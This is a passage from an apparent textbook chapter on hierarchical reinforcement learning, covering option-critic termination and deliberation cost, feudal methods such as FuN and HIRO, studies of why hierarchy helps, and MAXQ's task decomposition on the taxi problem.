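The update makes stopping in s′ more likely when continuing is worth less than choosing again, which makes the advantage negative, and less likely when continuing is worth more. This is the same comparison as in the interruption theorem, but each update changes the probability of stopping a little instead of ending the option outright.

In an early test in the four rooms, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and the option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents that used only primitive actions. Its options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had programmed it to treat doorways as special. The researchers also trained agents with eight options on four Atari games, and in three of them the agents beat DQN, a well-known method without options. When an agent had only two options in the submarine game *Seaquest*, one specialized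 in moving up and the other in moving down.

### Why learned options shrink

Bacon and colleagues also reported that learned options tend to get shorter during training. They expected this, because primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP and the reward alone doesn't favor longer options.

Suppose two options are worth 5 and 4.99 in some state, and the agent is following the second. That option's advantage is −0.01, so the update makes stopping more likely, even though switching gains almost nothing. If V is the value of the best option available, no option can have a positive advantage. The updates can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it, as Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *When Do Options Help?*.

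Options can also fail in the opposite way, when one never ends and handles the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) explains that both failures amount to ordinary reinforcement learning, because either the options are no different from primitive actions or the agent has a single policy for everything.

For the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage before each termination update. In the example above, this cancels the advantage of −0.01, so the update no longer makes the agent more likely to stop. Adding 0.01 worked, but they had no theory of what the number represented.

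### Charging for deliberation

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that a sensible agent takes account of its limited time and computing power. In the paper's model, the agent incurs a penalty η, called the deliberation cost, whenever it ends an option and chooses again, even if it picks the same option. Continuing an option adds no penalty.

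Longer options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with the same probability κ after every step, its expected discounted duration is

d = 1 / (1 − γκ)

and the average cost per step is η/d. An option that always stops after one step has κ = 0 and costs η per step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the duration is about 9.2 steps and the cost falls to about 0.11η per step.

Harb and colleagues first describe the aim as getting as much reward as possible while keeping total deliberation below a limit. That problem is hard to solve by trial and error, so they subtract the cost from the reward and maximize

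J = Q − ηD

where D is the expected number of terminations, with later ones discounted. In the termination update, the advantage A then becomes A + η, with values that include the cost. The update makes stopping more likely only if choosing afresh is better by more than η. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes the cost in the same way, as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one. If the agent counts only the immediate cost of stopping and ignores later ones, the rule reduces to the earlier fix of adding a small constant.

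Harb and colleagues tested this simpler version, among others, on four Atari games. The final scores were:

| Deliberation cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Without a penalty for stopping, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted one step. A moderate penalty produced longer options and better scores in all four games, but a higher one lowered the scores again. In *Amidar*, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the options ended at certain intersections, where the player has to choose a direction.

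The scores are better evidence for the deliberation cost than for options. Harb and colleagues built their agent on A3C, which doesn't use options. A3C's published scores in *Asterix*, *Breakout* and *Hero* are higher than those in any row of the table, although those tests started the games differently. When the agent also counted future deliberation costs, its results were erratic. It scored 8,700 in *Asterix* with η at 0.025 but zero in *Hero* with η at 0.005.

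The effect of a given η also varies between games, because it depends on how large η is relative to the option values. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, they would also have to multiply η by ten to keep the options the same length.

### What later work found

Liu and Jing tested whether the learned termination condition contributes anything. They trained option-critic agents in the four-rooms environment and compared them with agents that had to choose a new option after every step. With one, two, four and eight options, the agents with learned termination needed on average 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps to reach the goal, and the agents that chose at every step needed 963, 822, 384 and 122. Adding options therefore helped almost as much when no option lasted longer than a step.

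Liu and Jing traced the benefit to a flaw in how the options learn. With the original settings, an option's policy quickly settles on whichever action first looked good in a state and stops trying the others. In one version of the task, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But the chance that every option was stuck on a wrong action in a given state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. When they made the agent try a random action one time in ten during training, a single option reached the goal in about 37 steps, far fewer than eight options needed without that exploration.

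The interruption theorem does not justify learned termination either, because it assumes that the agent knows the correct values. Liu and Jing construct a case with one option that gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and another that always gives 0.5. The agent tries each twice, and with probability 1/16 the better option gives no reward both times. If the agent is then following the worse option and its exploration rule selects the better one, the termination test compares the estimates of 0.5 and 0 and keeps the agent on the worse option, so it never gets the evidence it needs to correct its estimate.

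Sticking with an option can also help when values are uncertain, though not dependably. If the current option is the best, the same test keeps the agent from wasting steps on worse ones. In another four-rooms comparison, based on steps taken during training, learned termination beat constant reselection by 12 to 24% with two options but lost to it by 11 to 37% with eight.

Liu and Jing call deliberation cost a stopgap because it makes options last longer without removing the pressure that shortens them, though they leave open whether it can be shown to help. That description is fair if the cost is only a way to get longer options. But if choosing an option really does use time or energy, an agent that ignores this is maximizing the wrong quantity, and longer options are the better policy.

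Most of this research has treated η as a setting to tune. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) describes it as hard to interpret, and Klissarov and colleagues say it is still unclear how to choose it for a given environment. *The Termination Critic* avoids the cost by training options to end in predictable states.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) lets the cost vary with the state. The target cost is the value of the current option minus that of the best alternative, or zero if an alternative is at least as good. The agent can't learn this cost by maximizing its reward minus the cost, because the easiest way to do that is to set the cost to zero everywhere, so the method trains the cost separately to match the target.

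In the four-rooms test, all the agents reached the goal, but the longest options gave the longest paths, so long options are not good in themselves. With a deliberation cost that depends on how long an option has already lasted, options averaged 27 steps and paths 69. With the value gap, options averaged 3 steps and paths 19. With no deliberation cost, options averaged 1.5 steps and paths 27.

Ammoura and colleagues also had agents steer a ball through a maze. After the goal was moved, agents using the value gap succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for agents using a fixed penalty. Results varied widely across the ten training runs, but the mechanism makes sense, because when the old behaviour stops working, its estimated value falls, and so does the penalty for abandoning it. The value gap is therefore a useful training signal, but it doesn't measure actual computation.

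### A case where switching has a real cost

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies deliberation cost to a mixture-of-experts language model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If the experts don't all fit in the graphics processor's memory, switching between them can mean loading new ones, which slows the model down.

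The model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and uses four per layer for each token. An option here is a set of 16 experts that a layer may use, and a small controller in each layer learns when to replace the set. Keeping only 16 experts per layer in memory saves about 4.7 gibibytes, or 37%.

On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the original model answered 71.5% of questions correctly and would have needed a new set at 58.6% of tokens. With η at 0.02, the controllers switched at 4.1% of tokens and accuracy was 64.0%. With η at 0.04, they switched at 1.2% and accuracy fell to 55.0%. Each accuracy figure comes from 200 questions and a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern was the same on two other benchmarks.

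Loading an expert takes time whether or not training penalizes it. But η is in units of the training reward, so someone has to choose how much accuracy to give up for fewer loads, and that choice determines how long the options last.

### Pricing the landmark task

The landmark figures show how such a price changes the best length of commitment. Suppose each check of whether to switch takes a fraction c of the time of one step. An agent that checks at every step needs the time of 474(1 + c) steps to reach the goal. An agent that never interrupts needs 600, ignoring the few decisions it makes at the landmarks. Checking at every step pays only while

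474(1 + c) < 600

so c must be less than 126/474, or about 0.27. If a check takes a tenth of a step, the agent that always checks finishes in the time of about 521 steps and wins easily. If a check takes half a step, it needs 711 and would do better to follow each option to its landmark.

The agent could also check less often. With c at 0.5, checking at every tenth step adds only 5% to the travel time. This would beat following every option to the end as long as the path stayed under about 571 steps, which leaves plenty of room for the extra steps the agent would take by cutting corners less neatly. When checks take no time, the agent loses nothing by reconsidering at every step. The longer each check takes, the longer the agent should commit to an option before reconsidering.

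The break-even time for a check also depends on the base time step. Suppose the modeller halves the step, while the paths and the time per check stay the same. The agent that checks at every step now makes 948 checks instead of 474, and checking that often is worthwhile only if each check takes less than about 0.13 of an original step. A check that took 0.2 of an original step would be worth making at every original step but not at every half step.

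## Feudal reinforcement learning: managers that set goals for workers

With options, a higher level exists only while the agent sticks with its choices. Feudal reinforcement learning instead divides the agent into a manager, which sets goals, and a worker, which receives a reward for reaching them. The two have different jobs even if the manager sets a new goal at every step.

Dayan and Hinton introduced the idea in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* in 1992 and tested it on a maze. They modelled the agent on a feudal estate, where each lord has complete power over those directly below but must satisfy the lord above.

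### One manager for each region

The maze is a square grid with a barrier in it, and the agent has to find a goal without knowing where it is. Dayan and Hinton divided the grid into quarters and kept dividing each part the same way, down to single squares. Each region has a manager, which commands the managers of the four regions inside it and takes commands from the manager of the larger region around it. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy is therefore also a worker, and only the lowest level moves the agent.

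Four of the five commands send the agent north, south, east or west into the next region of the same size. The fifth is to search for the goal inside the current region. Search is the only possible command at the top level, because there is nowhere to go outside the maze. At the bottom level, each region is a single square with nothing inside it to search, so only the moves are possible.

Suppose the agent is in the north-west quarter and the command is to go east. The manager of that quarter turns this into a command for the manager of the smaller region where the agent is, perhaps "go south" to get round the barrier. That manager chooses a command for an even smaller region, and so on down to a step onto a neighbouring square. A manager regains control only when the state changes at its level. The manager of the north-west quarter therefore gives its next command when the agent crosses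 from one of the quarter's four subregions into another, however many steps that takes.

Every manager uses Q-learning to minimize the length of the path. Its estimates depend on which of its subregions the agent is in and on the command the manager has received. Managers do not know at first what their commands mean, and they learn this by finding out which responses are rewarded.

When an outcome is bad, it can be unclear whether the manager chose a poor goal or the worker failed to reach a good one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the problem of assigning credit across levels. Dayan and Hinton dealt with it by updating a manager's estimates only when the agent had made the move that all the lower levels were told to make. If the command was to go south and the agent went east, the manager's estimates do not change.

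### Reward hiding and information hiding

Reward hiding means that a manager rewards a worker for carrying out its command, whether or not this helps the manager carry out the command from its own superior. Suppose a manager must get the agent into the eastern quarter, and it tells a worker to go south. If the worker instead strays through a gap in a barrier and ends up in the eastern quarter, the manager reaches its goal, but the worker gets no reward because it did not go south. If the worker goes south and reaches a dead end, it gets its reward even though the manager fails.

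Under this arrangement, the lower levels can become good at moving around the maze before the agent has ever found the goal, because they receive rewards for obeying even mistaken commands. In the option-critic method, by contrast, every option learns from the task reward, which may take a long time to arrive.

Information hiding means that each manager receives only the information it needs for its own choices. Workers don't receive the command given to their manager, and managers don't receive details of how their workers carried out a command, only whether the workers succeeded and the cost incurred.

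This can also make a worker act against the manager's aim. A worker told to go south might be next to a gap that leads straight into the eastern quarter. It doesn't know the larger command, so it has no reason to take this shortcut. Dayan and Hinton concede that a worker could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every worker knew every command above it, each would face a state space as large as the whole problem, which the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

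Dayan and Hinton were more worried about what the higher levels can't observe. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, each quarter is 16 squares wide. Going east into the next quarter takes one step from the eastern edge and at least 16 from the western edge, but both positions are the same state to the manager that chooses between quarters. If a barrier runs through the quarter, the command may be easy to carry out from one side and nearly impossible from the other. The process at the manager's level is no longer Markov, because what happens next depends on details missing from its state. They warn that this can make the problem insoluble, and suggest adding a method by Moore and Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to smaller regions.

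Dividing time can also hide information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that learn from stored records cut into pieces of fixed length. Even with unlimited data and no randomness in the environment, these pieces can make it impossible to distinguish the best policy from a worse one.

### The maze results

Dayan and Hinton compared their system with ordinary one-step Q-learning in a 32-by-32 maze. The feudal system was slower at first, because it wasted many actions on impossible commands and on searching in the wrong places, but it later learned its way to the goal much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the feudal system was again slow at first, because it kept searching the old location. It then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze.

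Tests on mazes of other sizes suggested that the feudal system overtakes ordinary Q-learning sooner on more complex tasks. Dayan and Hinton attribute its speed later in training to better exploration, since a high-level command can send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze. They made little effort to tune the learning settings and advise care in interpreting the results. The feudal system's slow start and later speed are therefore more informative than the size of the gap between the two methods.

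The feudal system also learned things it did not need for the current goal, such as how to go east between two quarters that were not on the route. This extra learning helps only if the goal later moves. For some tasks, training every worker to obey every possible command can be very inefficient, so Dayan and Hinton recommend the method mainly for environments where the tasks change.

Dayan and Hinton also call the division into quarters "fairly arbitrary", though they expected poor results if a large region did not consist of adjoining smaller ones. The choice of boundaries affects what the agent does. In one square of a smaller maze, the trained system preferred to go north although south was better, and they attribute the mistake to how they had divided the space.

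### FeUdal Networks

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks that play video games. Its system, FuN, has one manager and one worker. Video games have no ready-made grid of regions, so the manager learns its own representation of the game's state and sets goals within it.

A goal in FuN is a direction in which to change the state, rather than a specific state to reach. The worker can reliably shift the state in some direction but may be unable to reach an arbitrary point. The same direction, such as swimming up for air in a submarine game, can also be useful in many situations.

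The manager has a fixed horizon c, which the researchers set to 10 steps. If s is the manager's representation of the state and g is its goal, it adjusts the goal at time t in proportion to

A × ∇ cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ)

Here A is the manager's advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than the manager had predicted, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the manager's parameters. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The update turns the goal toward the direction in which the state moved over the 10 steps if the outcome was better than predicted, and away from that direction if it was worse.

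The worker receives an intrinsic reward, which comes from inside the agent, for following recent goals:

rᴵ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

Suppose c is 2 and both recent goals pointed east. If the state has moved north-east over the last step and due east over the last two, the cosines are 0.71 and 1, and the reward is about 0.85.

Under Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, the worker would not see the game's score. Vezhnevets and colleagues instead let it maximize the score plus α times the intrinsic reward, where α is between 0 and 1. In these games, a worker that received only the intrinsic reward did worse.

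The researchers compared FuN with a network with memory but no manager. They trained each with 100 random combinations of settings and reported the average of the best five. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with deadly traps and very few rewards, FuN got through the first room in under 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. The other network took over 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for the first room, and stayed there until about 900 million steps.

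FuN also did much better than the network without a manager in *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Amidar*, *Gravitar* and *Frostbite*, and in a set of three-dimensional memory tasks. The two were about equal in *Hero* and *Space Invaders*, and the network without a manager did better in *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that pursuing immediate rewards is enough in *Seaquest* and *Breakout*.

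Reducing the manager's horizon from 10 steps to one lowered performance, but by less than removing other parts of the design, such as directional goals. The manager was still useful when its horizon covered only the worker's next action.

### Relabelling goals when the worker changes

A manager learns what its commands achieve while the worker is still learning to carry them out. The same command can have different results over time, so the environment keeps changing for the manager. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a proof by Carvalho, Melo and Santos that Q-learning still converges to the correct solution at every level. They show that the manager's environment changes smoothly as the worker's policy changes, and that Q-learning converges in a changing environment if the environment eventually settles. The proof guarantees only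 eventual convergence, so the changing environment can still cause problems during learning.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with simulated robots in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to train both levels on stored experience, which requires much less practice. Their method, HIRO, corrects the records of old commands, which otherwise become misleading as the worker improves.

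HIRO's goals are desired changes in the robot's observed position and posture. If the robot is in state s and the goal is g, the worker's target is s + g. The manager sets a new goal every c steps. Between these steps, a fixed rule recalculates the goal so that the target stays in the same place. For example, if the goal is to move three metres east and the robot moves one metre east, the new goal is to move two metres east. The worker's reward at each step is minus its distance from the target, so it learns to reach goals even before the manager has learned to choose good ones.

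Suppose that early in training, a worker was told to go three metres east but moved only one. The stored record pairs the goal "three metres east" with a one-metre move. The worker has since improved and would now move all three metres, so HIRO replaces the stored goal with one that would make the current worker act as the old one did, probably "one metre east". The actions, rewards and final state in the record stay the same.

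To find the new goal, HIRO compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred and eight random variations on that change. It chooses the candidate g̃ with the highest value of

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is an action in the record, μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is what the current worker would do in the same state, and the sum covers the c steps. The best candidate is therefore the one under which the current worker's actions are closest to the recorded ones.

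The test robot was a four-legged "ant". HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts to reach the end of a U-shaped corridor, 92% of attempts to reach a target by pushing a block out of the way, and 66% of attempts to cross a chasm by pushing a block into it. A single policy with no manager made almost no progress, and a version with FuN's main features scored zero on all three tasks. Nachum and colleagues had to rebuild those features because FuN's code was not public, and they left FuN's own tasks out of the comparison, so the results do not show how well FuN performs in video games.

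HIRO often learned quite well without relabelling, though relabelling clearly helped in the two tasks with blocks. In a fourth task, where the ant collected apples and avoided bombs, training the worker first and then freezing it worked better, which suggests that relabelling is an imperfect correction. Freezing the worker hurt performance in the harder tasks, where the ant needed new movements as it reached new parts of the environment.

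### Testing why hierarchy helps

HIRO's success did not show which part of the hierarchy was responsible. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated this question. They point out that a flat policy, which chooses a primitive action at every step, can already be optimal in an MDP, so hierarchy can only make good behaviour easier to find.

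They tested four possible benefits:

- **Longer steps in training.** An episode contains fewer decisions for the manager, so information about a reward reaches the early decisions sooner.
- **Longer steps in exploration.** An agent that keeps to one course for a while covers more ground than one that changes direction at random every step.
- **Meaningful actions in training.** It may be easier to learn the value of moving two metres east than the value of a particular set of forces on the robot's joints.
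- **Meaningful actions in exploration.** Trying random destinations may be more informative than trying random forces.

The robot was again an ant, with four tasks. It had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor in AntMaze, push an obstacle aside to reach the target in AntPush, and push a small block to a target in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze. The researchers defined goals as changes in horizontal position, so the manager did not also have to learn what kind of goal to set. HIRO, a variant of HIRO, and a method based on options could all perform strongly, while flat agents made hardly any progress.

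First, the researchers separately varied the number of steps per decision in training and in exploration, which HIRO normally sets to 10 for both. In training, using more than one step per decision helped, especially in AntMaze and AntPush, but increasing the number further brought no consistent gain. In exploration, more steps per decision tended to help in every task except AntMaze. But even a manager that chose a new goal at every step often made some progress, so goal duration alone did not explain the gap between HIRO and the flat agents.

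Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each batch of its training data contained 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's, so it could benefit from HIRO's exploration while still learning from joint forces instead of goals. It also learned from multi-step rewards, which add up the rewards over several steps before using an estimate of later rewards. With three-step rewards, it performed about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in AntMaze. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but only its own experience still failed. The flat agents had lacked good experience to learn from, and meaningful actions made little difference to training.

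Finally, the researchers gave flat agents ways to explore that resembled hierarchical ones:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one policy to earn the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen goals. Every few steps, the agent picks one of them at random, with an 80% chance of picking the reward-seeking policy.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five policies to earn the task reward and picks one at random every few steps.

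Explore & Exploit matched HIRO in all four tasks except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble matched it in all except AntPush, where each fell short. Both methods almost always did better when they kept a policy for several steps than when they picked again at every step.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit in these tasks came from exploration. The two flat methods also show that an agent can do without parts of the feudal design. Explore & Exploit has a policy that pursues goals but no manager to choose them, and Switching Ensemble has no goals at all. Like HIRO, both make the agent behave consistently for a while before changing course.

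Although both methods are called flat, each contains several policies. Performance fell when the researchers combined these policies into one network, as it did when they combined HIRO's manager and worker. Some separation between policies was therefore useful even without a manager setting goals for a worker.

The researchers tested only fixed decision periods and a small set of robot tasks. They did not test whether a worker trained for one task helps with another, although Klissarov and colleagues list such reuse among the main benefits of hierarchy. Finding a good hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving a single task directly, so reuse may be what justifies the extra effort.

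### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, found more support for the exploration account in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Their controller acts as the manager and sets how much weight the worker gives each of five rewards: exploring the map, going back up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. The worker pursues that mixture, while the controller learns from the exploration reward alone.

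Over 40 billion training steps, this agent learned more slowly than its rivals at first, overtook them at about 5 billion steps and ended with a higher score, the same pattern as in the 1992 maze. Changing the controller's discount factor, which sets how much weight it gives to distant rewards, made little difference. Even with a discount factor close to 0.99, the agent beat a flat agent with a factor of 0.9995. Giving more weight to distant rewards should have helped if the advantage came from planning far ahead, so Matthews and colleagues credit exploration instead. They did not train a flat agent on the controller's experience, so their evidence is less direct than that from the shadow-agent test.

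Exploration can't explain every benefit of hierarchy. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and never explores, yet hierarchical methods do well. In one ant maze, the hierarchical method HIQL reached the goal 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat method that learned values in a similar way. Zhou and Kao (2025) investigated why in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*.

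One reason is that nearby goals make actions easier to compare. If the goal is hundreds of steps away, a single action hardly changes the estimated value, and errors in the estimate hide the difference. Zhou and Kao supplied a flat policy with value estimates based on nearer goals, which raised its success rate to 55%. They offer a second reason for the rest of the gap, which is that the records contain many good examples of reaching a state a few steps ahead but far fewer of reaching a distant one. HIQL's worker learns from better examples because it trains to reach nearby states.

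Their own method, SAW, keeps these advantages without a manager. It first trains a policy to reach nearby goals, then uses that policy to teach a single flat policy to reach distant ones. SAW had a higher average success rate than HIQL on 14 of 20 datasets and was at most three percentage points lower on the other six. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, SAW succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL.

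*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) helps to reconcile these results by distinguishing two ways to make long tasks easier to learn. The first is to shorten the chain of updates that carries reward information back to earlier states, and the second is to shorten the stretch of behaviour that one policy has to manage. Multi-step rewards do the first without a hierarchy, and HIQL does the second. The 2019 experiments showed that flat agents could get the first benefit, and SAW shows that they can get much of the second by using nearby goals only in training. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) likewise attributes the benefits of hierarchy to how it organizes exploration and learning, rather than to a wider range of possible policies.

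### Where the manager's time scale comes from

A component counts as the manager in these systems because it sets the worker's goal and determines at least part of the worker's reward. The manager and worker may also receive different information. These features don't specify how long a goal should last.

In the 1992 maze, the division of space determines each manager's time scale. A command to leave a region 16 squares wide usually takes longer than a command to leave a region two squares wide, so higher managers make decisions less often. A faster clock would increase the number of steps in each command without moving the borders. Dividing the maze into ninths instead of quarters would move the borders and so change when each manager regains control.

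In FuN and HIRO, the designer chooses the goal horizon, measured in steps. HIRO's simulator advances by a tenth of a second per step, so a goal that lasts 10 steps lasts one second. In FuN, the manager produces a new goal at every step, as often as the worker produces an action, and the worker follows the combined direction of recent goals. FuN's horizon of 10 steps therefore determines how far ahead each goal is set.

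Vezhnevets and colleagues also changed FuN's base time step. They first trained an agent that repeated each action for four frames, then transferred what it had learned to an agent that chose an action for every frame. To keep the manager working on the same timescale, they increased its horizon from 10 steps to 40 and adjusted its memory and the discount factors. The transferred agent did better than agents trained from scratch, and the division of work between manager and worker carried over to the new time step.

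The same choice arises in recent systems that use a manager inside a model's own reasoning. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) calls the number of internal steps between goals the "manager period" and treats it as the central design choice. If the period is too short, the worker can't make sustained progress toward any goal, and if it is too long, the goal becomes outdated. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) studies when to revise a goal, using a similar system because it lets researchers control exactly how long each goal stays active.

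A manager can also choose how long the worker follows its instructions. The NetHack controller of Matthews and colleagues picks this duration from a list the researchers supplied, which runs 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps. The amount of game time in a step also varies in NetHack. The agent can rest for 99 turns with three key presses by typing a number before the command, while key presses that only move through menus take no game time.

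*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes managers that act in response to events instead of at regular intervals. For a drone, the event might be a low battery or a shrinking safety margin. The designer still has to decide how low the battery must be before the manager takes over.

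## MAXQ: a task divided into subroutines

In FuN and HIRO, the designer decides how many steps a goal is meant to cover. MAXQ leaves that number open, and the designer instead specifies which states end each subtask and which smaller subtasks the agent may use to get there. The result resembles a program made of subroutines, except that the agent learns how to carry out each one. Dietterich (2000) defined the method and proved its main properties in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*.

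### The taxi problem

Dietterich explains MAXQ with a taxi on a five-by-five grid. Four of the squares are named Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. A passenger waits at one of these squares, and the destination is also one of the four. The taxi starts on a random square and has to drive to the passenger, pick them up, drive to the destination and drop them off.

The taxi has six primitive actions: moving one square north, south, east or west, Pickup and Putdown. Each action has a reward of −1, and a successful delivery adds 20. Trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place has a reward of −10. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones (γ = 1). A state consists of the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's position (the four locations or inside the taxi) and the destination (four possibilities), which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

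Dietterich divides the job into four subtasks:

- **Root** is the whole job. It can call Get and Put.
- **Get** collects the passenger. It can call Navigate and Pickup.
- **Put** delivers the passenger. It can call Navigate and Putdown.
- **Navigate(t)** drives to location t. It can call the four moves.

The task graph shows which subtasks may call which others. Get and Put can both call Navigate, so whatever the taxi learns about driving to Red while collecting one passenger also helps it deliver another. The graph doesn't specify the order of calls, so the agent has to learn that Get should drive to the passenger before trying Pickup.

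### What defines a subtask

Each MAXQ subtask has a termination predicate, which divides the states into active ones, where the subtask can run, and terminal ones, where it stops at once. Navigate(Red), for example, is active until the taxi is on Red. Each subtask also has a set of children, which are the primitive actions and other subtasks it may call. A subtask may not call itself, directly or through others, so the task graph has no loops.

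The third part is the pseudo-reward, a number the designer gives each terminal state to rate it as an ending. In his experiments, Dietterich gave terminal states that achieved the subtask's goal a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty, such as −100. Pseudo-rewards guide learning within the subtask and don't count toward the reward for the whole task. As with reward hiding in the feudal maze, a subtask can earn a good pseudo-reward for an ending that does not suit its parent task.

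A subtask with a policy is an option. Its initiation set contains the active states, and its termination probability β is 0 in those states and 1 in the terminal ones. In the four-room experiments, people wrote each option's policy, whereas a MAXQ designer specifies only which states end the subtask, and the agent learns the policy.

### The execution stack

The agent keeps track of unfinished subtasks on a stack, a list with each subtask below the one that called it. Suppose the taxi is one square south of Red, where the passenger is waiting. Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(Red), and Navigate(Red) moves the taxi north. After the move, the agent checks whether the new state ends any subtask on the stack. The taxi is now on Red, so Navigate(Red) ends and control returns to Get. Get calls Pickup and then ends, and Root calls Put to take the passenger to the destination, Blue.

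If the new state ends a subtask, every subtask below it on the stack also ends, even if unfinished. Suppose a driver's "overtake" subtask has called "change lane", and the lorry ahead turns off the road while the car is still moving out. "Overtake" ends because there is nothing left to overtake, so "change lane" ends too.

Michon's scheme does not specify how one level affects another, whereas MAXQ's stack provides a mechanism in each direction. When a higher subtask ends, the subtasks below it are cut short. If a lower subtask ends without success, perhaps because a junction is blocked, it returns control to its parent, which can choose a different route.

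Because of the stack, the present state may not be enough to predict the next action. In another version of the problem, the taxi uses fuel and has to visit a filling station. Two taxis could then be on the same square with the same amount of fuel, one driving to its passenger and the other to the filling station.

### Why each subtask is a semi-Markov decision process

The Get subtask chooses between Navigate and Pickup. Navigate may take one step or many, so this choice doesn't fit an ordinary MDP. But once Navigate's policy is fixed, it works like an option within Get.

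Dietterich proves that every subtask in a task graph is an SMDP once the policies of all the subtasks below it are fixed, for the same reason that an MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP. The reward for calling a child is the child's value, which is the expected total reward from the child's start to its end.

A parent task's SMDP keeps changing while its children are still learning, just as a feudal manager's environment changes while its workers learn. Dietterich's learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, nevertheless trains all levels at the same time. His convergence proof works upwards from the primitive actions. Once the estimates at one level settle, the SMDPs at the level above become stable, so the estimates there can settle too.

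Ties complicate the proof. Two policies may be equally good for a child but leave its parent in different states, so the parent's SMDP depends on which policy the child adopts. Dietterich therefore assumes that the agent always breaks ties in the same order.

### The completion function

Let V(i, s) be the total reward the agent can expect from state s until subtask i ends. Suppose subtask i begins by calling child a, which takes N steps and ends in state s′. The rewards during those N steps have an expected total of V(a, s). The rewards after them, up to the end of subtask i, are worth V(i, s′), discounted by γᴺ for the delay. Averaging over all the ways in which the child might end gives

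Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + Σ P(s′, N | s, a) γᴺ V(i, s′)

where Q(i, s, a) is the value to subtask i of calling a in state s. Dietterich names the sum the completion function, C(i, s, a). It is the reward the agent can expect for completing subtask i after a has ended. The equation then becomes

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

If a is a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way into the value of the child it calls and the reward for completing a. The splitting stops at a primitive action, whose value is its expected one-step reward.

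For the taxi one move from its passenger and seven from the destination, the value of the whole job is

V(Root) = V(north) + C(Navigate(Red), north) + C(Get, Navigate(Red)) + C(Root, Get)

= −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10

The move north has a reward of −1. It completes Navigate(Red), so the completion value for Navigate(Red) is 0. Get still has a Pickup left, with a reward of −1, so its completion value is −1. Root still has seven moves and a Putdown left, with a total reward of −8, plus 20 for the delivery, so its completion value is 12. These four values sum to 10, which is also the total reward for the whole trip, counting ten actions at −1 each and 20 for the delivery.

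The agent stores only the completion values and the rewards of the primitive actions. When a child ends, the agent updates its parent's completion value much as in Q-learning:

C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ V(i, s′)

If the estimate of C(Root, Get) is 8, α is 0.25 and the state after Get has a value of 12, the new estimate is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9.

Pseudo-rewards would distort these values. If Navigate had a penalty of −100 for ending in the wrong place, Get's estimate of the value of driving might include that penalty as if it were a real reward. MAXQ-Q therefore keeps two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-rewards, and the subtask uses it to choose among its children. The other leaves them out, and the parent uses it to calculate the value of calling the subtask.

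### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

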